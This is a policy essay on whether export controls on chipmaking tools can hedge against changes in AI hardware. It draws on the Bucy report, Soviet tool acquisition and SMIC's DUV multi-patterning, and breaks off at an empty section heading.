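# Export controls on chipmaking tools as a hedge against changes in AI hardware

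## How advanced chips are made and why some would control the tools

Export controls require firms to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since 2018 the United States has used them to slow China's progress in advanced computer chips, including the chips that train and run AI models. Some of the controls cover the chips themselves, and others cover chipmaking tools, the machines that make chips. Official texts call these tools semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME).

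Export controls on chips must specify which chips they cover, so they go out of date when engineers design different ones. Supporters of controls on chipmaking tools think those controls would stay relevant longer, because every advanced chip needs the tools, whatever its design. They argue that a government can therefore limit who will be able to make AI hardware in ten years without predicting what that hardware will look like. Judging this hedge argument requires a basic understanding of how chips are made.

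### From wafer to package

A chip begins as a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and most of the work is adding and removing material. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The steps can be understood as a cycle that the factory (a "fab") repeats for each layer of transistors and wiring.

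A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, in the most demanding cases one layer of atoms at a time. The fab spreads a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist over the film. In the next step, lithography, a machine called a scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the photoresist from a photomask, a plate that carries the design. A developing bath washes away part of the photoresist, and an etch tool, usually with a plasma, cuts into the film where no photoresist covers it. Cleaning tools strip off the remaining photoresist. For the layers that form transistors, an ion implanter also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Polishing machines flatten the surface, a step called chemical mechanical planarization (CMP), and inspection and metrology tools look for defects and measure whether the new layer lines up with the ones below. The cycle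 then repeats for the next layer.

Lithography limits how fine the pattern can be, and that limit depends heavily on the wavelength of the light. Immersion DUV machines print with deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (nm) through a layer of water. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm, which is much harder to produce and steer. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House official's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the process. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning each into a plasma that gives off the light, and a series of mirrors carries the light to the wafer. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and travels in three Boeing 747s. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it has never shipped one to China. China can still buy some immersion DUV machines, the best kind available to it. DUV machines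 still pattern most layers of every modern chip, and a fab can get finer features out of them by printing one layer in several exposures (multi-patterning).

The industry names its manufacturing generations, or process nodes, in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, though it no longer corresponds to any physical dimension of the chip. Nodes of 28 nm and above usually count as mature.

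After the last layer, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and mounts the ones that work. The share that work is called the yield, and a low yield can make a technically successful process commercially useless. Packaging used to be the easy part, but it has become difficult for AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that do the calculations behind AI models. Advanced packaging places the processor right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. Separate fabs make this memory, using their own deposition, etch and lithography machines.

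A chip's design enters this process mainly through the photomasks. To switch from making GPUs to making TPUs, or an accelerator not yet invented, a fab needs new masks and perhaps adjustments to its recipes, but it keeps its scanners, etchers and deposition chambers. This is why some argue that controls on these tools are a hedge against changes in AI hardware.

Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for these machines, according to McGuire: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has broken down the 2024 market by type of tool and by the supplier's home country.

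| Tool | What it does | Largest shares of world sales, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | prints the pattern | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Deposition | adds thin films | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Dry etch | removes material with plasma | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| CMP | flattens the wafer | United States 60% |
| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | join chips closely in one unit | United States 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% |

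Sales figures lag behind technical ability, and the averages obscure large differences between types of tool. Chinese firms have 7% of the market for deposition tools but less than 1% for atomic layer deposition, the type that matters most at the leading edge. They already have 69% of the market for testers for linear and discrete chips, where the technical barriers are lower.

Tools account for 70–80% of the cost of a new fab, which IAPS puts at $10–20 billion. Each wafer passes through the fabrication tools repeatedly, and a fab missing any one kind, such as etchers, scanners or deposition tools, can't produce chips. A country that supplies one kind of tool can therefore block a whole fab by withholding it, provided no other country sells an equivalent. The United States is in that position for several kinds of tool, but not for lithography scanners, which come from the Netherlands and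 Japan. To restrict scanners, Washington needs either those countries' consent or a legal claim on their exports.

### The kinds of control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US export controls and has several ways to define which exports they restrict.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control exports by item (a type of machine), by buyer or by end use. An item control is countrywide when it requires a licence for every buyer in a country. Since October 2022, BIS has applied a countrywide control to a set of tools that China would need for advanced production. To control by buyer, BIS uses the Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence. It added the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of logic chips, in 2020. An end-use control requires a licence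 even for an otherwise unrestricted machine if the buyer is likely to make advanced chips with it.

These controls differ considerably in how well they work. An entity-based control covers only listed companies, so a Chinese firm can evade it by setting up or working through one that isn't listed. End-use controls depend on knowing what happens inside Chinese factories, which BIS cannot inspect without the Chinese government's permission. Enforcing a countrywide control requires knowing only where the machine is going. McGuire wants more countrywide controls for this reason, and IAPS likewise judges that the most effective restrictions have been those that kept a machine out of China entirely, above all the restriction on EUV machines.

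Controls can also apply after a tool is sold, because the machines need spare parts, software and visits from engineers. US rules stop Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs and block most Chinese toolmakers from getting American components. When McGuire testified in November 2025, the Netherlands and Japan largely had no such servicing rule. McGuire thought China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's help.

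The most far-reaching instrument is the foreign direct product rule, through which the United States claims authority over goods that foreigners make abroad. For example, an etching machine built outside the United States contains chips that were made with American tools. Under the rule, the machine therefore counts as a product of American technology, and its maker needs a US licence to send it to a restricted Chinese factory. The rule can reach almost any modern machine, since practically all of them contain chips and no one makes advanced chips without American tools. BIS extended the rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024 but exempted 33 friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, hoping they would tighten their own controls. Much of the later argument in Washington, including over the MATCH Act, a bill of April 2026, is about that exemption. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to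 Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) explains that the bill aims to narrow the differences between the American, Dutch and Japanese rules.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which took over the Cold War controls on sensitive technology in 1996, covers chipmaking tools and has more than forty member states. It adds new controls only by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a proposal. The important new controls have therefore come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan under their own national laws.

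### How the limits on chips kept moving

The case for looking past the chips rests partly on what happened after October 2022, when BIS first restricted AI accelerators by performance. A chip fell under the rule only if it passed two thresholds at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give them as data links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 4,800, where

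TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) the chip can perform, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 150 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is exactly at the threshold.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both thresholds. The company cut the speed of the links to 400 gigabytes a second, left the computing power for AI unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

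In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed link speed from the test and added a threshold for "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area) to prevent further workarounds. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. The next month Nvidia announced the H20, which again offered something valuable that the thresholds did not measure. It had fewer processing cores but kept very fast memory, which suits it to inference, the running of finished models. BIS required a licence for the H20 in the spring of 2025, then approved it for sale in August.

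The limits have also been loosened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set new thresholds at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applications to sell chips below these thresholds to China, including Nvidia's H200, went from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that making the H200 exportable cut the TPP gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best exportable one from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The latest revision, in November 2026, covers chips located outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

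Only some of this counts in favour of tool controls. The A800, H800 and H20 are examples of the problem the hedge is meant to address, in which the seller redesigns a chip so that the rule doesn't cover it. The H200 decision was a choice by the US government to allow more sales, and a government that wants more sales can loosen the rules on tools just as easily. The tool rules have also changed. BIS revised them in 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added machines for advanced packaging. The claim can therefore only be that tool rules are harder to design around than chip rules. A chip company can release a variant for the Chinese market within months, whereas a scanner or an etcher takes many years to develop, and a rule that covers the whole type leaves the seller less room to redesign.

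### Tools before chips

The proposal to start with the tools entered AI policy before any of this, and for a slightly different reason. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on which emerging technologies it should control. Matheny (2019), replying on 10 January as director of CSET, assessed each ingredient of AI. Matheny argued that software is easy to copy and nearly impossible to define tightly enough for a licence rule, and that chip designs are easy to steal. Chips themselves are easier to control, but a ban would push other countries to build up their own production and so erode an American advantage. Matheny saw manufacturing equipment as a better target because the machines are large and fragile, and so would be hard to steal or smuggle unnoticed. They were also expensive, at $120 million for a set of the newest lithography equipment and over $10 billion for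 the equipment in one fab, and they drew on decades of production experience at a few firms in democratic countries. Matheny added that existing controls on such tools had not led anyone to replace them.

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) proposes controlling the tools first and holding off on broad chip controls until that is done. Flynn's example, which Matheny had also used, is the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. US export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors for the machine. China instead used a processor of its own design, the SW26010, and less than a year and a half later TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, a title it kept for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese industry gained the money and the experience. Flynn suspects that the fab made the SW26010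 with imported tools that the United States had allowed it to buy, under a programme that waived individual licences for approved Chinese buyers.

The SW26010 is a good illustration but thin evidence. A processor usually takes more than eighteen months to design, so much of the work on it probably came before the refusal, and the effect of the control was to guarantee the chip a customer. A state-funded prestige machine is also the easiest case for substitution, because nobody has to make a profit on the chips. Selling millions of accelerators in competition with Nvidia would be harder.

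Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, argued that the United States and its allies should refuse export licences to China for "chokepoints", the inputs that only they could supply, especially EUV and the most advanced DUV lithography. They should keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial uses and restrict them only for particular users and purposes, such as military AI. The aim was to keep China dependent on imported chips, so that it could lose access to them if it misused them. In October 2022, the United States restricted tools, as Khan had advised, but also restricted chips much more broadly than he had proposed. The reasoning still applies under the broader controls. McGuire argues that America's ability to regulate chip exports to China depends on China being unable to make those chips itself.

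These three worried about substitution, the risk that China would learn to make chips if it were denied them. None wrote chiefly about changes in AI hardware, but the hedge argument extends their reasoning about who can make chips to chips that do not exist yet.

### Four premises

Set out in full, the hedge argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, will need many advanced chips, whatever their design.
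2. Those chips will need the same tools.
3. The countries that supply the tools can withhold them, and will.
4. Replacing the tools will take China longer than the advantage has to last.

Training frontier AI now takes many chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number of GPUs for one frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000. That could change if better methods reduce the need for computing power.

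Today's AI chips also share manufacturing tools. Most come from versions of a single 5 nm process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that only two or three plants can run it. In the future, memory might become the scarce part of an AI system, or someone might build a useful accelerator that doesn't need the finest lithography.

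Together, the suppliers can certainly withhold the machines, but they may not be willing to. Each of the big toolmakers was drawing about 40% of its revenue from China when McGuire testified. In 2024, the three American ones sold over $20 billion of tools there, ASML over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion. A ban reduces sales for the companies of the government that imposes it, and each government in the group gains if another's ban is stricter than its own.

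The evidence is mixed on how long China would need to replace foreign tools. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to bring EUV to market, and its chief executive said in late 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years from matching its best machines. But Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that export controls have rarely held back a technology for long. They cite an earlier control on tools, Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop its rivals in America and continental Europe from acquiring the technology. Stratfor's *China* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Chinese firms had begun making immersion DUV scanners and were working on EUV prototypes.

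The premise also depends on how long the advantage has to last, which the debate often leaves vague. A delay of five years may satisfy someone who expects the decisive years of AI development to fall before 2030, but even fifteen would not be enough for someone who wants to keep China dependent indefinitely, as Flynn hoped to do "into the foreseeable future".

The cases below test each premise in turn. The first is a precedent, the 1976 Bucy report, in which Pentagon advisers recommended controlling manufacturing know-how ahead of finished products.

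### Keeping an agreement possible

The purpose of export controls on chipmaking tools has so far been to keep one group of countries ahead of another. Recent work on AI risk gives a second reason to restrict the tools that would apply even if nobody cared who was ahead.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what would leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they one day decided they had to. In the plan Barnett considers, states would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips from the factory so that none go anywhere else. Tracking is feasible only because so few factories and suppliers are involved. If many countries had fabs that could make AI chips, inspectors would have to watch all of them, including those in states that had refused to join. Barnett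 therefore wants to keep the supply chain concentrated, and recommends that, at a minimum, chipmaking tools go only to countries likely to accept verification later.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) had already listed restrictions on equipment and materials among the measures that act early, before there are any chips to find. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter about tools than about chips, because a country might join, buy tools, build up an AI chip industry and then withdraw, keeping factories that would go on producing for many years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that controls on chip factories become less effective as an agreement permits less computing power, presumably because smaller and less advanced factories then begin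 to matter. Tracking the tools along with the chips would partly offset this.

Preserving the U.S. lead and verifying a future agreement call for the same rules in the short run, but the two goals can conflict later. CSET finds that export controls have sped up China's efforts to make its own tools, since Chinese fabs that cannot buy abroad have a strong reason to develop machines with domestic suppliers. If those efforts succeed slowly, the United States still gets its years of lead, but the verification regime faces a second complete supply chain, from scanner to packaged chip, that no Western government can monitor or shut off. People who support tool controls for the sake of a future agreement therefore have more reason to worry about China's response than those who support them to preserve the lead.

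### Slow to act, and no help if chips matter less

Even if all four premises hold, the hedge has two limits. The first is that it works slowly. A ban on selling chips takes effect with the next shipment, but under a ban on selling tools, the country's factories can keep producing chips with the machines they already have (the installed base). The effect appears only over the following years, as the factories fail to expand or improve as they otherwise would have.

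Buyers who expect a ban can lengthen that delay by stockpiling machines. China bought 15 to 20 of ASML's immersion DUV machines a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024, which was 70% of the world total by McGuire's figures. Its total imports of chipmaking tools reached a record in 2025, according to Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). Many of those machines went into mature-node factories, but many tools can be used for both mature and advanced nodes. McGuire expects that China could keep its existing 7 nm lines running for the foreseeable future unless foreign servicing stops. The controls seem to have had a large effect eventually. IAPS expects that in 2026, seven years after the Dutch government stopped the sale of EUV machines, Chinese production of AI chips will be 1–2% of what US companies produce. A government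 that wants results within a year or two therefore has to restrict the chips as well.

The other limit is that each year researchers find ways to reach a given level of AI ability with less computing power. The estimates that Barnett collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year. Even at the low end, the requirement would fall 27-fold in three years. Suppose a country has a fiftieth to a hundredth of the leader's chips, roughly the gap in production that IAPS describes. At a 3-fold reduction a year, after about four years it could do what takes the leader's whole supply today. At 60-fold, it could do so after about one year.

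How much of a problem this is depends on the goal. The leader in chips may keep its lead in AI, because it can use the better methods too. An agreement to keep AI below some dangerous level of ability is more vulnerable, because reaching that level takes less and less hardware, conceivably just a single consumer GPU. Barnett's plan therefore includes limits on AI research, enforced by keeping track of the researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

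## A Cold War precedent: the Bucy report of 1976

In the 1970s the United States faced a similar choice between controlling products and controlling the means of making them. It coordinated its export controls with allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body founded in 1949. Its members, which included the United States, Japan and most of NATO, kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and other Communist countries. During the détente of the 1970s, members made thousands of exceptions each year, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study comparing CoCom with today's controls on China. The Pentagon asked a task force of its Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers, what most needed protecting.

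J. Fred Bucy, executive vice president of Texas Instruments, led the task force. It had subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (chips). Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the chip subcommittee, with members from Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Motorola. They knew chipmaking firsthand, but their companies stood to gain from one of the task force's main recommendations, to make finished products easier to export.

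### Know-how before products

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a Defense Science Board task force report usually called the Bucy report, concluded that design and manufacturing know-how was the most important thing to control. The task force's four subcommittees had each reached this view separately. For jet engines the critical knowledge lay in design and development, while the chip specialists considered manufacturing know-how "uniquely central" to their industry. Taking a finished product apart rarely reveals how it was made, so the task force wanted to free most products from control and judge the rest by what a buyer could do with them. By that standard it might still have restricted Nvidia's best accelerators, which are valuable even to a buyer who learns nothing from them about making chips.

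The task force gave priority to three categories of export. The first was arrays of know-how, which combined a large body of design and manufacturing information with extensive teaching, as when a Western firm builds a complete factory and trains its staff. Such a deal could pass on nearly all of current American practice fairly quickly, and the buyer could develop it further. The second was "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing. The third was products, such as computers and jet engines, that came with sophisticated instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them, although the know-how in those instructions was usually some years old.

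Of the ideas in the report, keystone equipment is the closest to the later argument for controlling chipmaking tools. A machine is keystone if it completes a production line and is the only unique equipment on it, the rest being general-purpose. A buyer who already has the general-purpose machines can run the whole line after one purchase, without learning how to design the product. The task force thought computer-controlled process, inspection and test equipment often qualified. Such equipment was fast, precise and flexible enough to make several products. Its flexibility anticipates the hedge argument, since a flexible machine keeps its value when the product changes.

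The report's keystone test fits a modern chip factory less neatly. An EUV scanner is clearly keystone equipment, but the etchers, deposition chambers and inspection tools used alongside it are also specialized. Governments that want to stop a factory therefore have more machines to choose from than the task force imagined, but they also have to maintain a longer control list.

The subcommittees also ranked machines below teaching. They ordered 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness, from complete factories at the top to trade exhibits at the bottom. Manufacturing equipment sold with know-how came sixth, and the same equipment without know-how came eleventh. The report is thus a better precedent for controls on training, servicing and engineers' visits than for a general ban on machines. The task force worried about Americans working as consultants for Communist factories, a concern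 that the present US ban on servicing advanced Chinese fabs also addresses. Flynn's 2020 proposal to control tools before chips gives products low priority, as the report did, but puts more weight on machines.

### Which leads can last

The task force did not expect controls to preserve every lead. It distinguished evolutionary advances, which are small improvements that come from daily practice, from revolutionary ones, which depart from current practice and lift a country to a level it might not reach by small steps even after years. When two countries are on the same evolutionary track, the gap narrows even with controls, because the follower benefits from its own work and from whatever spreads from the leader. In such cases, the task force thought officials should compare what a buyer would gain immediately with what it would soon achieve anyway.

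The Bucy report recommended withholding all the key elements of a revolutionary advance. Few people understand such an advance at first, and those who understand it know that it is valuable. If the advance brings a different technology into manufacturing, a follower also has to build up new experience before it can use what it obtains.

EUV lithography fits the description of a revolutionary advance well because it uses a new kind of light source and optics. Immersion DUV is closer to an evolutionary one, since Chinese fabs already have the machines and gain experience with them every day. By the task force's reasoning, withholding EUV should protect a lead for longer than restricting immersion DUV. The fourth premise of the hedge argument, that replacing the tools will take China longer than the advantage has to last, may therefore be true of only some machines.

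The task force also warned that once a country has know-how, nobody can take it back or control what the country builds on it. Suppliers keep some control over machines after delivery, because they can stop providing parts and servicing.

The Bucy report gave little weight to end-use promises, in which a buyer agrees to use a machine only for civilian production. A machine that can make military parts can still make them after its owner signs such a promise. Safeguards such as site visits were not much better, because the seller had to report its own customer's violations, and its staff might have to do so in a hostile country without diplomatic protection. Bucy's covering memorandum advised against using end-use promises at all. Today's end-use controls on chipmaking tools have much the same weakness.

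### A short list that grew

Congress adopted part of the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979. *The Control of Military Electronics Manufacturing Technology* (Naviaux, 1983) explains that the act directed the Defense Department to develop a list of critical technologies. The Militarily Critical Technologies List emphasised arrays of knowledge and equipment, as Bucy's group had recommended, but officials used it only as guidance when deciding on licences. A separate Commerce Department list determined which exports needed a licence.

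Congress later required the government to merge the two. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by a National Academies panel, concluded that this was practically impossible. It described the military list as a long catalogue with no apparent priorities, and judged Bucy's criteria "theoretically sound" but not always useful in practice. A licensing officer needs to know whether a particular machine is on the list, and a principle about know-how does not settle that.

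The task force had hoped to shorten the lists drastically so officials could concentrate on the few dangerous transactions. The reverse happened in the United States. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* found that two-thirds of a sample of licence applications were for items that any CoCom member could ship to China without first asking the others. One US customs officer abroad told the study's panel that his office spent most of its time chasing personal computers.

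*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes some of this growth to the Bucy report itself. Officials who control products can try to separate military from civilian buyers, but the same manufacturing technology serves both, so controlling it restricts more of the economy. Washington then pressed its allies to adopt the broader controls in CoCom. It is hard to establish how far they did so because of the report, and in 1987 the panel was still asking for a shorter CoCom list. Modern tool controls are subject to the same pressure to expand, since most chipmaking tools serve mature-node fabs as well as advanced ones.

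### What the Soviet Union acquired

While Washington argued over the lists, the Soviet Union was buying and stealing chipmaking tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints a CIA account of more than ten years of these acquisitions, which were worth hundreds of millions of dollars and covered every stage of production.

| Stage | Western equipment that the Soviet bloc acquired |
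|---|---|
| Preparing wafers | crystal pullers, growth furnaces, slicers, polishing units |
| Making masks | design software, pattern generators, photorepeaters, electron-beam equipment |
| Building the devices | mask aligners (the lithography machines of the time), diffusion furnaces, ion implanters, etchers |
| Assembly and testing | scribers, bonders, probe testers, final test equipment |

The CIA estimated that this equipment and know-how, if combined, could meet 100% of Soviet military needs for high-quality chips, or half of all Soviet needs for chips. Much of it came through dummy companies in the West, which bought machines and shipped them by roundabout routes. Richard Mueller, a West German, had more than 75 such firms at one point, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*. Between 1978 and 1983 he used them to deliver computers and chipmaking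 tools worth many millions of dollars.

A 1985 update from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, put the total at more than 2,500 pieces of chipmaking equipment over about a decade. It also described two separate Soviet programmes. One obtained single items to copy, such as a memory-chip tester from the American company Fairchild, which saved Soviet engineers several hundred person-years of work. The other bought machines in quantity to put straight onto production lines.

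The CIA estimated what skilled operators could have done with the equipment, and Soviet factories may have achieved much less. The National Academies panel noted that American firms opening plants abroad needed great care and considerable time to reproduce a product, even with full access to the equipment and every detail of the process.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union legally bought a well-known example of keystone equipment, American machines for grinding the small precision ball bearings used in missile guidance systems. The CIA thought a few machines would have been enough to supply the missile designers. But several other countries sold similar machines, and the CIA believed that Soviet factories could probably have made equally good bearings on their own machines, though this would have taken longer and they would have had to reject an abnormally large share of the bearings. A state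 that badly wants a product can thus get around a keystone control by accepting a low yield, as China has since done with advanced chips.

### Why the Soviet Union stayed behind

Soviet chipmaking lagged, but it is unclear how much the controls contributed. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, records that defenders of the existing system hoped only for delay. They accepted that a Communist country could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, from another supplier or by developing it at home.

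Estimates of the delay vary. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls and had served on Bucy's task force, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports both estimates, which come from a department with an interest in showing that controls mattered. The National Academies panel put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and did not think the gap was closing.

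The panel also had some evidence from Soviet documents that a KGB officer passed to French intelligence in 1981. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of the Western items they sought and obtained were under some form of export control. The share was the same in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s, when Western controls had been looser. But the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements each year, and Western intelligence thought they were paying at least twice the market price for illegal purchases. The panel concluded that controls made acquisition harder and more expensive but rarely stopped it. It thought most of the benefit came from controlling a narrow range of goods, including advanced equipment for making dense chips. This finding is about the best support the period offers for concentrating controls on chipmaking tools.

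Historians put more weight on the Soviet economy. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls Philip Hanson's work authoritative. Hanson judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, but he also found that Soviet enterprises had little reason to take risks with new technology, and that importing Western chemical plants had left the industry dependent on more imports. Managers at one plant made a British supplier rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and the number of turns. Chris Miller argues that copying kept Soviet chipmaking behind, because Western industry had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced and equipped a plant. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet system held the country back more than CoCom did.

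If that is right, the Soviet Union might have lagged about as far behind without any controls on tools, and its experience is poor evidence that such controls would hold back a country that is good at absorbing technology.

### From the Soviet Union to China

The supply of chipmaking tools is much easier to control now than in the 1970s, when the tools were simpler and more companies made them, so the Soviet Union could assemble production lines through front companies. Bucy's task force found that firms' reluctance to share their secrets did not protect American know-how in chips, where some companies sold what their competitors considered proprietary. It did protect know-how in jet engines, and the task force attributed this to few suppliers, long development times and heavy capital costs. Lithography now resembles jet engines in all three respects. The comparison is only partly reassuring,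 because the task force added that a then-recent incident suggested foreign jet-engine makers were no more resistant to Communist offers than anyone else.

China is a much stronger buyer than the Soviet Union was, though. The CIA's figures imply that high-quality military chips made up about half of all Soviet demand, and a Soviet toolmaker had no large commercial chip industry to sell to. A Chinese toolmaker can sell to commercial fabs, learn from their complaints and spend the revenue on a better machine. The decades-long Soviet lag is therefore a poor guide to how long China would need to replace the tools.

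Allied cooperation is also harder to sustain now. In 1987 the chairman of the National Academies panel said that the United States could control very few items alone, as *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls* reported, and this is still true for lithography. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of CoCom members' total trade, whereas the big toolmakers now depend heavily on sales to China. CoCom also met regularly, and its decisions applied to every member at once. Even so, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg broke its rules in the 1980s by selling computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had earlier refused to sell to the Soviet buyers but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

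## Chinese 7 nm and 5 nm chips made without EUV machines

Governments have withheld EUV lithography much as the Bucy task force advised doing with revolutionary advances. McGuire recounts that in 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML export EUV machines to anyone in China. Huawei, China's leading designer of phone and AI chips, could still order from TSMC and was the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV. US controls ended that access in late 2020, and Huawei had to look for a manufacturer in China.

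By 2022 SMIC was selling 7 nm chips without owning an EUV machine (Fedasiuk and Torres, *The Lithography Loophole*, American Enterprise Institute, 2026). TSMC had also made its first 7 nm chips with DUV alone several years earlier, so SMIC's achievement was less surprising than many thought at the time. SMIC's second version of the process, N+2, reached Huawei's phones in late 2023. The third, N+3, followed in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030 phone processor, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025).

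### Printing lines finer than the light allows

Engineers describe a dense pattern by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The finest pitch a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k reflects how hard the fab pushes the process. It can't go below 0.25. The best immersion machines have an NA of 1.35, so with k at 0.28 they reach 2 × 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 80 nm. A standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, reaches about 33 nm even at a much easier k of 0.4.

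The finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, so SMIC needs multi-patterning to get there from 80 nm. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) measured the pitch by slicing through a Kirin 9030 chip and examining the slices under an electron microscope.

The simplest kind of multi-patterning splits a layer between two photomasks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with photoresist again, and prints the missing lines. Each new line has to land midway between its neighbors. If the lines are meant to be 20 nm wide and 20 nm apart, an error of 4 nm leaves gaps of 16 nm and 24 nm, and short circuits are more likely across the narrower gaps.

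For the finest layers, fabs use a method that avoids this particular error. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins of its transistors, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, in roughly this way:

1. The scanner prints parallel lines at a pitch of 128 nm, which is easy for an immersion machine, and an etch tool copies them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition tool covers the lines with a thin, even film.
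3. An etch tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the two sides of each line.
4. A further etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls, called spacers, now stand where each line was, and the pitch is 64 nm.
5. The fab repeats steps 2 to 4 with the spacers as the new lines, which brings the pitch down to 32 nm.

The process is called double patterning if it stops after step 4 and quadruple patterning if it continues through step 5. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning for the fins and the lowest layer of wiring, and double patterning for the next two layers. The spacers line up by themselves because the film grows on the lines. But they only produce long, unbroken lines, and a circuit needs lines that start and stop. Further exposures therefore have to cut the lines, and those cuts must line up with features about 32 nm apart.

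Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that about a dozen of its layers need two, three or four exposures with immersion DUV. They estimate that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, which also has EUV machines. Each extra exposure also needs its own coating, developing, etching and cleaning.

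Extra steps lower yield because their losses multiply. If a fab adds 30 steps and 99% of the chips survive each one, only 74% survive all 30. Small errors also build up in working chips. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires in N+3 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, a result of the repeated spacer steps. TSMC's comparable process, N6, has a wider pitch of about 40 nm in its lowest wiring and needs only double patterning there.

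The spacer method shifts much of the patterning work from scanners to deposition and etch tools, markets that American companies dominate. A fab without EUV therefore depends more on machines that the US government can restrict without Dutch cooperation. This supports controls on a broad set of tools and complicates the idea that lithography is the only chokepoint.

### Between 7 nm and 5 nm

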